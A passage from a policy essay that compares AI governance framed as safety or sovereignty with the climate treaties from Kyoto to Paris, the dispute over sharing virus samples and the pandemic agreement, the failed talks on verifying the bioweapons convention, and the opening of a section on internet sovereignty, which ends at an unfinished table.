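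Changes over time are better evidence of whether one kind of spending has crowded out the other. In Britain, funding for both testing and domestic AI has grown. In the United States, the testing budget stayed flat in cash terms, so it fell slightly after inflation. India's cabinet approved its programme in March 2024, before the Seoul summit. The imbalance in India's spending therefore cannot have resulted from the later change in the declarations, though it may reflect the same priorities.

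Britain's October 2026 package even gave more new money to security than to the Sovereign AI Fund, which received an extra £60 million. Besides the £120 million for the institute, the Treasury promised £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. Most of the security money was for biological and cyber threats, which can come from hostile states or criminals. Only the institute's share is likely to pay for research on loss of control, and the Treasury did not say how much of it would.

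### Did the frame cause any of this?

A government may both talk about sovereignty and subsidize data centres because it wants economic growth, so a match between its words and its budget does not show that the words influenced the budget. Elections, industrial interests and competition with other countries could also have changed both.

British policy fits this rival explanation well, because concern with growth came before concern with catastrophe. Ritchie and colleagues report that a House of Lords committee concluded in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". In 2021 the government planned to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and a year later it told regulators to prioritize real, high risks over hypothetical ones. The safety institute and the Bletchley summit came only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had alarmed people. Ministers returned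 to the earlier emphasis on growth in 2025.

The turn towards security also began before the institute changed its name. Sims reports that the government launched a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.22 million. Its partners included universities, the intelligence agencies and the institute itself, which was still called the AI Safety Institute.

In the United States, the 2024 election explains much of the change. The new administration revoked Biden's order before Vance spoke in Paris and before Lutnick renamed the institute. Because the same officials changed both the vocabulary and the policy within a few months, it is hard to tell whether one caused the other. Industry may also have influenced them, but the centre's role as a contact for companies is weak evidence of that, since a testing body needs access to companies' models however AI is framed.

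AI bills sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died because the government suspended Parliament, according to Faveri and colleagues, so it would be a mistake to attribute every failed AI bill since 2024 to the sovereignty frame.

Events can also increase spending on safety while governments are talking about sovereignty. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links Britain's October 2026 funding package to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had put governments under pressure to act. The announcement used both frames, promising protection from new threats and less dependence on other countries. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

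The remits of the two renamed institutes are where the frame is most likely to have had an independent effect. Once ministers had defined the British institute's subject as security, bias looked out of place, even though nobody had shown it to be less harmful. The American mission to study "demonstrable risks" may have made loss of control look out of place in the same way. But politics in Washington may explain both changes, so even these cases are uncertain.

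Dated internal documents would help separate the explanations. If officials decided to drop a subject before anyone proposed the new name, the name cannot have been the reason. Budget requests might show whether a team received less money after it had to justify its work on national security grounds.

Researchers could also compare institutes that changed their names with those that did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that loss of control was the subject of 30 percent of papers at the renamed institutes before the change and 20 percent afterwards. If the share at the other institutes fell from 30 to 22 percent over the same period, most of the decline had some other cause:

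(20 − 30) − (22 − 30) = −2 percentage points

The estimated effect of renaming would be a fall of 2 points, not 10. The estimate would still be rough, because there are few institutes and because the governments that chose a new name may have planned to change the research anyway.

Laws allow a similar comparison with more cases. Faveri and colleagues cite data sets by Faveri and Marchant that contain more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 standards. Researchers could sort these documents using the seven risk domains in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository. A count by date and risk could show whether rules on loss of control became rarer after 2024 while rules on national security became more common. Researchers would have to record whether each text is binding, since a passing mention in a strategy has much less effect than a duty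 backed by a fine.

The most direct test would be an experiment that randomly assigns finance officials to receive a proposal for testing AI models titled either "AI safety" or "AI sovereignty", with the same content, cost and list of dangers. If officials gave similar amounts under both titles, the title would probably matter less in real budgets than elections, incidents and the price of chips.

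## What happened when climate agreements moved from shared targets to national pledges?

Climate negotiators made a change similar to the one at the AI summits, and its results can be checked against annual global greenhouse gas emissions. In 1997 they set binding targets for industrialized countries. By 2015 they had switched to pledges that each country writes for itself. Far more countries took part, and emissions have since grown more slowly but have not clearly begun to fall.

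### Kyoto's binding targets

In December 1997, members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) agreed in Kyoto that industrialized countries would together cut their emissions to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. The UNFCCC's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) set a limit for each of these countries, calculated as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, multiplied by five to cover the five-year period. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year and had a limit of 92 percent could emit 460 million tonnes over the period. If it needed to emit more, it could buy allowances from a country with some to spare.

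The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada, which was far above its limit, withdrew before it could face a penalty. The 36 countries that fully took part produced only about 24 percent of world emissions in 2010.

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen used the final accounts to show that all 36 participating countries complied, though nine had to use allowances or credits from abroad. As a group, the countries did better than they had promised, mostly because of "hot air", the spare allowances that Russia and its neighbours held because their industries had collapsed after 1990. Emissions elsewhere kept rising, so governments could comply fully with the agreement while the problem got worse.

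### The fight over outside checks at Copenhagen

More than a hundred leaders met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to decide what would follow Kyoto's first targets, which ran out in 2012. One of the hardest disputes was over who could check whether a country had kept its promises. The Nation's *Climate Clash in Cancún* compares the system for measuring, reporting and verifying emissions to a tax form, because it ensures that a ton of carbon dioxide counts the same in France as in China. The United States and China agreed on how to measure and report emissions, but not on who had the authority to verify them.

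President Barack Obama tried to reassure China, telling the conference that checks "need not be intrusive or infringe upon sovereignty", but that without accountability any agreement would be "empty words on a page". China was not persuaded. Dialogue Earth's *When China said no* recounts Western press reports that Premier Wen Jiabao was so unhappy with the American demand that he sent a vice-minister to meet Obama in his place. China also opposed a global target of halving emissions by 2050.

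*The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (Bodansky, 2010) describes a compromise under which developing countries would verify their own actions and report on them every two years. Other governments could then discuss the reports under guidelines that would "ensure that national sovereignty is respected". Only actions supported with foreign money would face international verification. Industrialized countries still had to accept outside checks, but each could now choose its own target, base year and accounting rules.

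About 25 leaders had negotiated the accord, and a few excluded governments, including Sudan and Venezuela, called this a "coup d'état" against the UN. The conference therefore only took note of the text. Even so, by February 2010 more than 90 countries, which produced over 80 percent of world emissions, had submitted plans or asked to be associated with the accord.

The plans fell short of the accord's goal of limiting warming to 2°C, but Bodansky saw a potential breakthrough. China, India, Brazil and South Africa had agreed for the first time to list their pledges in an international document and let others examine them. He thought this might be the most that climate diplomacy would achieve for some time, though governments went further in Paris six years later.

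### Pledge, report and review

Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, governments aim to keep warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, instead of being assigned a share of the necessary cuts. Countries submit new pledges every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last.

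Under the Paris Agreement, a country must submit a pledge and pursue policies to achieve it, but has no legal duty to reach the target. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct. *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* distinguishes these binding obligations from the agreement's aspirational goals.

Suppose a country pledges to cut its emissions by 20 percent but is on course to cut them by 8 percent. It has to report its emissions and its progress, normally every two years. Independent experts check the report against common guidelines and point out where the country could improve, and other governments discuss its progress with it. Neither the experts nor the other governments can fine it, and the committee that deals with compliance must be "non-punitive". Every five years, starting in 2023, governments assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake", which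 is meant to inform the next round of pledges.

The Paris Agreement put rich and poor countries under largely the same system of reporting and review, even though Article 13 requires that system to be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and "respectful of national sovereignty". *パリ協定の解説 第13条（透明性）* (Masuda [増田], 2018), a commentary by a Japanese official who worked on the negotiations, explains that developing countries had previously reported their emissions at no fixed interval and without a review of those figures. A group of emerging economies wanted to keep separate rules for rich and poor countries, while Japan, other rich countries and some Latin American states wanted one system for everyone. The agreed system allows flexibility for developing countries that need it.

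The agreement therefore gave governments more freedom over their targets but also subjected more governments to outside review. An AI agreement could make the same trade by letting each state choose its own rules if it reports on them and lets others examine the results.

| | Kyoto, 1997 | Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses a country's target? | Governments together | Each government | Each government |
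| Share of world emissions covered | About 24 percent in 2010 | More than 80 percent by February 2010 | Nearly all at first; about a tenth less without the United States |
| Who faces outside review? | Industrialized countries | Industrialized countries fully, others mostly through consultation | Everyone, with flexibility for developing countries |
| What if a country misses its target? | It must make up the excess later, plus 30 percent | No penalty | No penalty |

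In *Is Enhanced Transparency the "Backbone" of the Paris Agreement?*, Van Deursen and Gupta question the common assumption that mandatory reporting and review can fill the gaps left by voluntary targets. The assumption holds only if voters, investors or other governments use the reports and care that a country is behind, and if its leaders care what they think.

### Have the pledges worked?

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' pledges with what the Paris goal requires. Its October 2026 report estimates that the world will warm by 2.6°C this century if countries carry out their pledges in full, and by 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Both figures are well above the goal.

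Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, reports that the new pledges would reduce emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Staying below 2°C would require a cut of about 24 percent, and the lowest path still available, which passes 1.5°C and returns to it by 2100, would require 45 percent. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion.

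There has been some improvement. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 but have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016, and that the 2025 total of 58.4 billion tonnes was about the same as in 2024. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*.

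It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the Paris Agreement. Solar and wind power spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and some of that growth would have happened without any agreement. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments might have adopted many of those policies anyway.

Many governments were also late with their latest pledges, although the agreement requires a new one every five years. Anderson (2025) reports in *World on Track for 2.8°C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable* that only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the end of September 2025. Those 60 accounted for about 63 percent of emissions. A year later, about two thirds of countries had submitted new pledges.

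The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump in 2020, returned under Biden in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the UNFCCC, the underlying treaty. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the US departure from Paris would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. This may help explain why projected warming if pledges are fully implemented rose from between 2.3 and 2.5°C in that report to 2.6°C in the next year's.

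Respect for sovereignty was supposed to make the agreement easier to join and to stay in. It brought in China and India but did not keep the United States, even though the country could have rewritten its own pledge and faced no penalty for missing it.

### Breadth against depth

An agreement can ask a lot of a few countries or a little of many. Its effect on the world total is the share of emissions it covers multiplied by the average cut, as an example with invented numbers shows:

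- A strict agreement covers 25 percent of emissions and cuts them by 5 percent: 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 percent of the world total.
- A loose agreement covers 95 percent and cuts them by 2 percent: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 percent of the world total.

The loose agreement removes about 50 percent more emissions than the strict one, although it requires less than half the effort from each country. It would match the strict one even if its average cut were only 1.3 percent. If a country with 11 percent of world emissions left, the loose agreement would still cut world emissions by 1.68 percent.

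This comparison assumes that countries do what they say. If the members of the loose agreement deliver less than about two thirds of their pledges, the strict one cuts more. Governments may also pledge cuts that were going to happen anyway. If half of the 2 percent cut would have come from cheaper solar power, the loose agreement itself removes only 0.95 percent. Kyoto had the same problem with hot air, so binding targets do not guarantee real effort. Under a strict agreement, factories can also move to countries without limits. If a fifth of the agreement's cut reappears elsewhere, it removes 1 percent.

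The best argument for the Paris Agreement is that a strict agreement covering everyone was never possible. The US Senate would not have ratified binding targets, and China and India would not have accepted them. Critics can reply that a smaller group might have gone further and used tariffs to pressure the rest. Neither side can prove its case, since nobody has tried the alternative on a large scale.

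### Climate change at the Security Council

While the UNFCCC's members were moving towards national pledges, some governments tried to make climate change a matter of international security. Britain held the first UN Security Council debate on the subject in April 2007. Pacific island states, which could lose much of their land to rising seas, compared the danger to that of guns and bombs. China and many developing countries objected that the Council was the wrong place to discuss it, since it has only 15 members and five of them have a veto. But in 2011 the Council agreed on a statement that climate change could aggravate existing threats to peace in the long run.

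Ireland and Niger went further in December 2021, proposing a resolution that would have made climate-related security risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. More than 110 countries co-sponsored it and 12 Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained. India argued that climate policy belonged in the UNFCCC, where every country has a say and rich countries have greater responsibilities.

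If the resolution had passed, peacekeepers and mediators would have paid more attention to drought and failed harvests, which is useful in the Sahel, but it would not have required anyone to cut the emissions that cause climate change.

In *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016), Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann compared the effects of security language in the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey, distinguishing dangers to a state's territory, to individuals and to the planet. They found that such language could raise awareness and help justify climate measures, but mostly ordinary ones rather than emergency powers. The effects depended on who or what was described as being in danger. Americans often spoke of threats to national security, which brought the armed forces into the debate and led to military planning for a warmer world, while Congress failed to pass a comprehensive climate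 law. Germans spoke more of dangers to individuals and the planet, which supported ambitious policies to cut emissions. Security arguments also helped in Mexico, which passed a general climate law in 2012, but had little effect in Turkey.

Four countries are too few to separate the effect of language from other influences. Germany, for example, had a strong environmental movement before anyone there called climate change a security problem. But the American case suggests that presenting a shared danger as a national one may lead officials to prepare for its effects at home instead of preventing it.

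### Which climate risks gained attention?

Energy supply gained attention because it affects a government directly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union sped up its plans for renewable energy to buy less Russian gas. Concern about supply can therefore help the climate, but not always. A solar farm and a domestic coal mine both reduce dependence on imported gas, but only the solar farm reduces emissions.

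Adaptation, which means preparing for the effects of warming, was a side issue at Kyoto but has its own article and global goal in the Paris Agreement. Finance also became more prominent. At Copenhagen, rich countries set a goal of mobilizing $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020, which according to the OECD they first reached in 2022. Masuda attributes the wide range of subjects in Paris mainly to developing countries, so adaptation and finance probably gained prominence because more countries had a say, and national pledges alone would not have achieved this.

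The rules no longer covered total emissions. The Paris Agreement set a stricter temperature goal than before, and UNEP measures each year how far national pledges fall short of it, but no government is responsible for closing the gap. Each can meet its own pledge while the pledges together remain far too small. Emissions from international shipping and aviation fit poorly into national pledges because they do not clearly belong to any country. The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to pursue limits on them through the UN's shipping and aviation agencies, whereas the Paris Agreement does not mention them.

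### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Emissions add up, so if nine of ten equal emitters stopped completely, they would prevent nine tenths of the pollution even if the tenth did nothing. A severe AI accident could work differently. Nine careful developers make a disaster less likely, but their care does not reduce the damage if the tenth loses control of a system that can do harm worldwide. An AI agreement may therefore fail if it leaves out the most reckless developer, even if its coverage is 95 percent, which would be a success for a climate agreement.

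Emissions can also be measured in tonnes, which are the same everywhere, and reviewers can compare a country's figures with its fuel use. The danger of an AI model has no such unit, so a government could report faithfully on its AI policies every two years without anyone learning whether the models were safe.

One advantage for AI is that an agreement on loss of control would need far fewer members than one on emissions, because only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models. National pledges suit AI's energy use much better than they suit loss of control, since the electricity data centres consume can be metered and added up.

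## What happened when governments claimed sovereignty over virus samples?

In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Its government argued that viruses found in Indonesia belonged to Indonesia, and said it would share them only if it could expect vaccines in return. The refusal threatened the world's ability to detect a flu pandemic early. It also pushed governments to negotiate over who gets vaccines, and those negotiations are still unfinished.

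### Why Indonesia stopped sharing

Flu viruses keep changing, so WHO's laboratories need fresh samples to check whether a strain has begun to spread more easily between people and to prepare vaccines against it. Countries had sent samples for decades without a treaty requiring it. Indonesia's samples mattered more than most. *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong, 2018) counts 116 human cases of bird flu there between July 2005 and December 2007, the most in the world, and 81 percent of the patients died.

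*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) links Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples to a vaccine that an Australian company developed from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that developing countries provided the viruses while companies in rich countries turned them into products that developing countries could not afford.

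The problem was supply as well as price. An Indonesian official quoted in Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (2007) called the system an "unfair mechanism" and pointed out that manufacturers could make enough vaccine for only a tiny fraction of the world's people.

WHO uses virus samples both to track threats and to help make products against them, such as vaccines. Indonesia refused to share samples for tracking until it got a better deal on the products. In March 2007, the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, produce and stockpile vaccines, but the offer did not end the dispute.

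On May 23, 2007, WHO's members agreed on a resolution at their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly, asking the director-general to set up a vaccine stockpile, find ways to distribute pandemic vaccines fairly and draft new terms for sharing viruses. Indonesia sent some samples from two fatal cases in Bali that September but kept its position. *Indonesia sees progress on bird flu sharing* (Rondonuwu and Davies, 2008) reports that in December 2008 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, still wanted the details of a new system settled before ending the boycott.

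### Can a country own a virus?

"Viral sovereignty" became the name for the idea that a state has sovereign rights over viruses within its borders, and so may decide who gets them. Indonesia borrowed its legal argument from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that gives governments authority over access to genetic resources in their territory. Anyone who wants such a resource must first get the government's consent and agree terms with it. The treaty's definition of genetic material includes material of "microbial" origin, which seems to cover a flu virus.

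Fidler thinks the argument stretches the treaty too far. Developing countries had wanted protection against "biopiracy", in which foreign companies profit from plants and knowledge that local people have cultivated. Indonesians had not cultivated H5N1, and their government was trying to eliminate it. A flu virus is also most useful to humanity when many laboratories can study it.

The United States relied on a different agreement, WHO's revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. Governments must give WHO "public health information" about events that could become international emergencies. American delegates argued that this information included virus samples, which had to be shared "without preconditions". However, the regulations' list of such information includes laboratory results and case numbers but not samples. A separate article covers transporting "biological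 substances and diagnostic specimens", which suggests that negotiators did not regard these as information. Negotiators had also dropped an earlier clause that named "information, materials and samples" separately. The wording therefore supports Indonesia's position, despite the regulations' purpose being closer to the American one.

Fidler suspected that neither side wanted a definitive legal answer. Indonesia had the samples, and whoever needed them had to bargain.

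The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 strengthened the position of countries like Indonesia by adding detailed rules on consent and benefit-sharing to the biodiversity convention. It asks governments to consider health emergencies but leaves them to write their own access laws. Brazil and Namibia have such laws. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* notes that Brazil can also draw on its own research and pharmaceutical production when it negotiates, so a law alone does not ensure a fair share of the benefits.

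### The bargain of 2011

In May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which covers flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic. Countries are supposed to send samples promptly to WHO's network and let its laboratories pass them on. Although the Framework is not a treaty, a manufacturer that wants samples has to sign a binding contract with WHO.

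A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer must choose at least two commitments from a list. It can donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine output to WHO as it comes off the production line, or reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price. It can make similar promises about antiviral drugs, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay annual contributions, which together cover about half the network's running costs.

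WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 contracts, which secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production for WHO. Companies have also paid $350 million, which has supported laboratories, disease surveillance and drug regulation in 86 countries. Even if all of that money had gone directly to those countries, each would have received only about $270,000 a year on average.

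*Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (2026) calls the Framework the only functioning global system of its kind in public health. The money and contracts are real, but the main promise is untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. The contracts bind companies but not the governments of the countries where their factories are. In 2021 India held back exports of COVID-19 vaccines during a severe domestic outbreak, and another government could do the same with flu vaccine. The companies are not entirely satisfied, and their international federation demanded an audit of WHO's flu programme in November 2026, according to International Health Policies' *IHP News 907* (2026).

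### A pandemic agreement without its central annex

No such contracts covered COVID-19 vaccines, and rich countries bought most of the early supply. In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that extends the idea behind the flu bargain to other pathogens. In committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part.

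Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The 20 percent is roughly double what the flu contracts have secured, but Africa alone has nearly a fifth of the world's population.

None of this is in force. Governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. It was due in May 2026, but that month the Assembly gave negotiators another year. After a ninth formal round of talks in November, governments repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Formal talks resume in January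 2027.

One dispute is about when a company's obligations begin. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialized countries warned that applying every obligation from the earliest stage of research could slow scientists, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system. The Assembly has since told negotiators to prepare legally binding contracts, but their content is still undecided.

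Governments also disagree about who should hold the material. African countries want the countries that provide samples and raw genetic data to keep control of them, and outsiders to get access through a network that WHO coordinates. The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Both sides would give each sample a permanent identifier so that others can trace its origin.

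The African position reflects the same distrust that Indonesia expressed in 2007. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria rejected "a system of access by design and benefit by convenience" at the November talks. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries that wants stronger guarantees of fairness, said no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic.

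Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that access to virus samples is the wrong thing for these countries to bargain with. A manufacturer can often get a pathogen or its genetic sequence elsewhere, and proving which sample it used may be impractical. Conditions on access also hinder scientists who need to collaborate quickly. Love would instead have governments impose obligations when they authorize and buy the finished products, a step manufacturers cannot avoid.

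Pakistan answered a similar objection in November, saying that availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. Traceability helps countries learn what their samples led to, but it gives them little bargaining power if a company already has the sequence it needs. Love's alternative also has a weakness, because the governments with the largest medicine markets are mostly those that already get vaccines first.

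### How much delay did sovereignty cause?

| Case | What was late | How long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, H5N1 flu | Virus samples | Most of 2007, then incomplete sharing with a boycott still in place in December 2008 | Deliberate refusal to win access to vaccines |
| Brazil, Zika, 2016 | Samples and data | Until the virus reached Puerto Rico and researchers could get it there | Largely Brazil's access law |
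| China, new coronavirus, January 2020 | Genetic sequence | More than a week | Government control of information |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ebola, 2026 | Detection of the outbreak | Part of the early weeks | Partly a common test that missed this species |

Sovereignty claims clearly caused the Indonesian delay. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* called the refusal to share samples potentially dangerous for public health everywhere. The world was exposed to that danger even though no pandemic strain emerged in Indonesia during the dispute, because nobody could have known in advance that none would.

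In the Brazilian case, *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* attributes the delay in getting samples to a law on access to genetic resources. The delay ended when the virus crossed a border, which supports Love's point about weak leverage. But relying on the virus to spread is a poor solution for public health, because other people had to fall ill before researchers could get samples easily.

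Chinese government laboratories had decoded the coronavirus, but the authorities restricted publication, and a team in Shanghai released a sequence on January 11, 2020. The state was using its authority over information within its borders, which is sovereignty in a broader sense. The delay had little to do with vaccines or benefit-sharing, so changing the rules on who profits from samples would not have made the sequence appear sooner.

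The 2026 Ebola outbreak is evidence that sovereignty does not cause every delay. Researchers shared virus genomes early, although the annex was unfinished, but testing faced obstacles that an agreement on sovereign rights would not remove. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* (2026) explains that the rapid test health workers routinely used did not detect this species, Bundibugyo. It also lists unreliable power, slow sample transport and a shortage of trained technicians among the obstacles.

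Four cases do not show how often countries withhold samples. A list of famous delays makes the problem look more common than it is because it leaves out the thousands of routine shipments that attract no attention. It can also miss laboratories that never request a sample because they expect the paperwork to take months.

### Whose outbreaks counted as security threats?

Before the Indonesian dispute, governments increasingly presented epidemics as a security threat that all countries shared. The UN Security Council debated AIDS in January 2000, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 made revising the health regulations more urgent. Rich countries had a good reason to pay for surveillance abroad, because an early warning from Jakarta would protect people in London, but they had less reason to make sure that people in Jakarta got the vaccine.

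Irwin, who studied the Indonesian case, asks "whose security for whom?" and warns that treating health as a security issue can make countries protectionist. Indonesia's own account, *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), describes how some wanted countries to share viruses unconditionally for risk assessment, while others put sovereignty, transparency and fairness first. Both sides were describing real problems, and the same country could be harmed by both.

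Ebola shows the same unfairness in which vaccines and treatments get developed. Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo species for almost 20 years when the 2026 outbreak began, but it had no approved vaccine or treatment. allAfrica's *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years* argues that political attention and money decide which diseases become priorities, and that threats to wealthy countries get more of both. The only licensed Ebola vaccine is for the Zaire species. Focusing on Zaire also made medical sense because it had caused the largest outbreaks, but by mid-November Bundibugyo had killed more than 5,600 people.

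Sovereignty over samples would not have produced a vaccine that companies had no reason to develop. Even access to experimental treatments was uncertain. The US government owned the existing doses of one leading antibody treatment and committed some to trials, but nobody had decided how patients would get it after the trials ended.

Some health officials and drug company executives now want to return to the language of security. At a conference in October 2026, they urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence", a national security asset, instead of optional health spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). This might protect budgets from cuts, but it might also lead countries to stockpile for themselves, which would leave poorer countries with the problem Indonesia complained about.

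### When a powerful state refused inspections

Rich countries also use sovereignty to withhold what others need. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors to check whether members obey it. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a secret weapons programme, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. They also feared that visits would expose biodefence research and drug companies' trade secrets. Many other governments, including American allies, thought imperfect checks were better than none. The negotiations collapsed that year, and the convention still has no verification system.

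The first American objection had some force, since the Soviet Union had hidden an enormous weapons programme after joining the convention. But without inspections, it is also easier to cheat and harder for an innocent government to prove that it is not cheating. In this case others needed access to laboratories, and the United States had a great deal to protect because it had many of the most advanced ones.

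### What could a country withhold in AI?

Indonesia's refusal worked because other countries needed its local strains and could not easily replace them. Experts had known for years that poor countries would struggle to get pandemic vaccines, but the problem became urgent for everyone else only when they lost access to the samples. Most governments that objected to the AI safety agenda as a project of rich countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

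Chips and the most capable AI models are easy to restrict, but the countries that control them are mostly already in the lead. The United States can withhold chips from countries that fear missing out on AI, whereas in the flu dispute, a country that feared missing out on vaccines held the scarce virus samples. In AI, the same legal power over exports therefore tends to protect the existing distribution of benefits.

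Data are more like virus samples. A government could refuse to let a foreign company use hospital scans or recordings of a minority language unless the company promised affordable access to the resulting model. This might work for data that exist nowhere else. It would give the government little leverage over text already online, and a company can often train on another country's scans instead. Once a company has a copy of the data, the government also has trouble getting it back.

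Biodiversity negotiators have tried to avoid this problem with genetic data. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a 2026 draft decision, keeps an indicative contribution of 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue for companies that use such data. A company with $10 billion in revenue and $1 billion in profit would contribute $10 million either way. A similar charge on AI companies would not require anyone to prove which country's data had improved which model, though governments would still have to persuade or force the companies to pay.

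Access to customers may be a better bargaining tool than data, for the reason Love gives about medicines. A government can set conditions on the AI systems that hospitals, schools and ministries buy. A small country that does this alone risks losing the product, but suppliers would find it harder to ignore a group of countries buying together.

Reports of AI failures also resemble virus samples in that they can warn people elsewhere. Suppose hospitals in one country discover that a widely used model sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose. The health ministry could keep the details secret until the developer promised better service in the national language. But it would have little leverage, because other countries use the same model and might find the fault themselves, and patients could be harmed while it bargained. The ministry would do better to share the warning at once and demand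 improvements when it renews the contract. It would have more leverage if the fault appeared only in the national language, but then its own patients would be most at risk.

Researchers studying loss of control need access to the model itself, and sometimes to the laboratory that built it. American and Chinese companies hold most of the important models, and their governments could forbid foreign testing on grounds of security or trade secrets. As in the biological weapons talks, the countries with the most to reveal would then be best able to refuse access.

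## What happened when states claimed sovereignty over the internet?

Governments at the United Nations have disagreed since 1998 about what makes the internet dangerous. The United States and its allies mostly want to protect networks and data from attack, while Russia, China and some others also want to protect the state from information they consider harmful. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty against cybercrime, which 96 countries have signed. Its list of crimes mostly follows the narrower Western view. But countries that join rely largely on their own laws to decide which other crimes are serious and how to protect people from the police.

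### Cybersecurity and information security

In the narrower view, security is a property of computers. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) quotes a 1991 American report that defined security as "protection against unwanted disclosure, modification, or destruction of data in a system".

Russia's term "information security" also covers what people read. Alexander Seger, former head of the Council of Europe's cybercrime division, traced the idea in Just Security in October 2025. In its 2000 doctrine, Russia aimed to prevent illegal "psychological influences on the mass consciousness of society". In 2009, Russia, China and four Central Asian states agreed to counter threats such as information that "distorts the perception of the political system".

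Suppose a journalist posts documents showing that a minister took bribes. An official concerned with cybersecurity might worry that someone will break into the journalist's account, while one concerned with information security could treat the post itself as the attack.

Russia brought information security to the UN in 1998, with a resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote. The Assembly asked governments how they would define the basic terms, and they still have not agreed. Western governments also treat some content as a threat, especially when a foreign state spreads it. The EU banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in 2022, and Seger lists Russian information operations during elections alongside hacking.

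### What governments agreed to

The table compares the main texts. Its membership figures for the two cybercrime treaties come from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) and *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

| Text | Risks covered | Who accepted it | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
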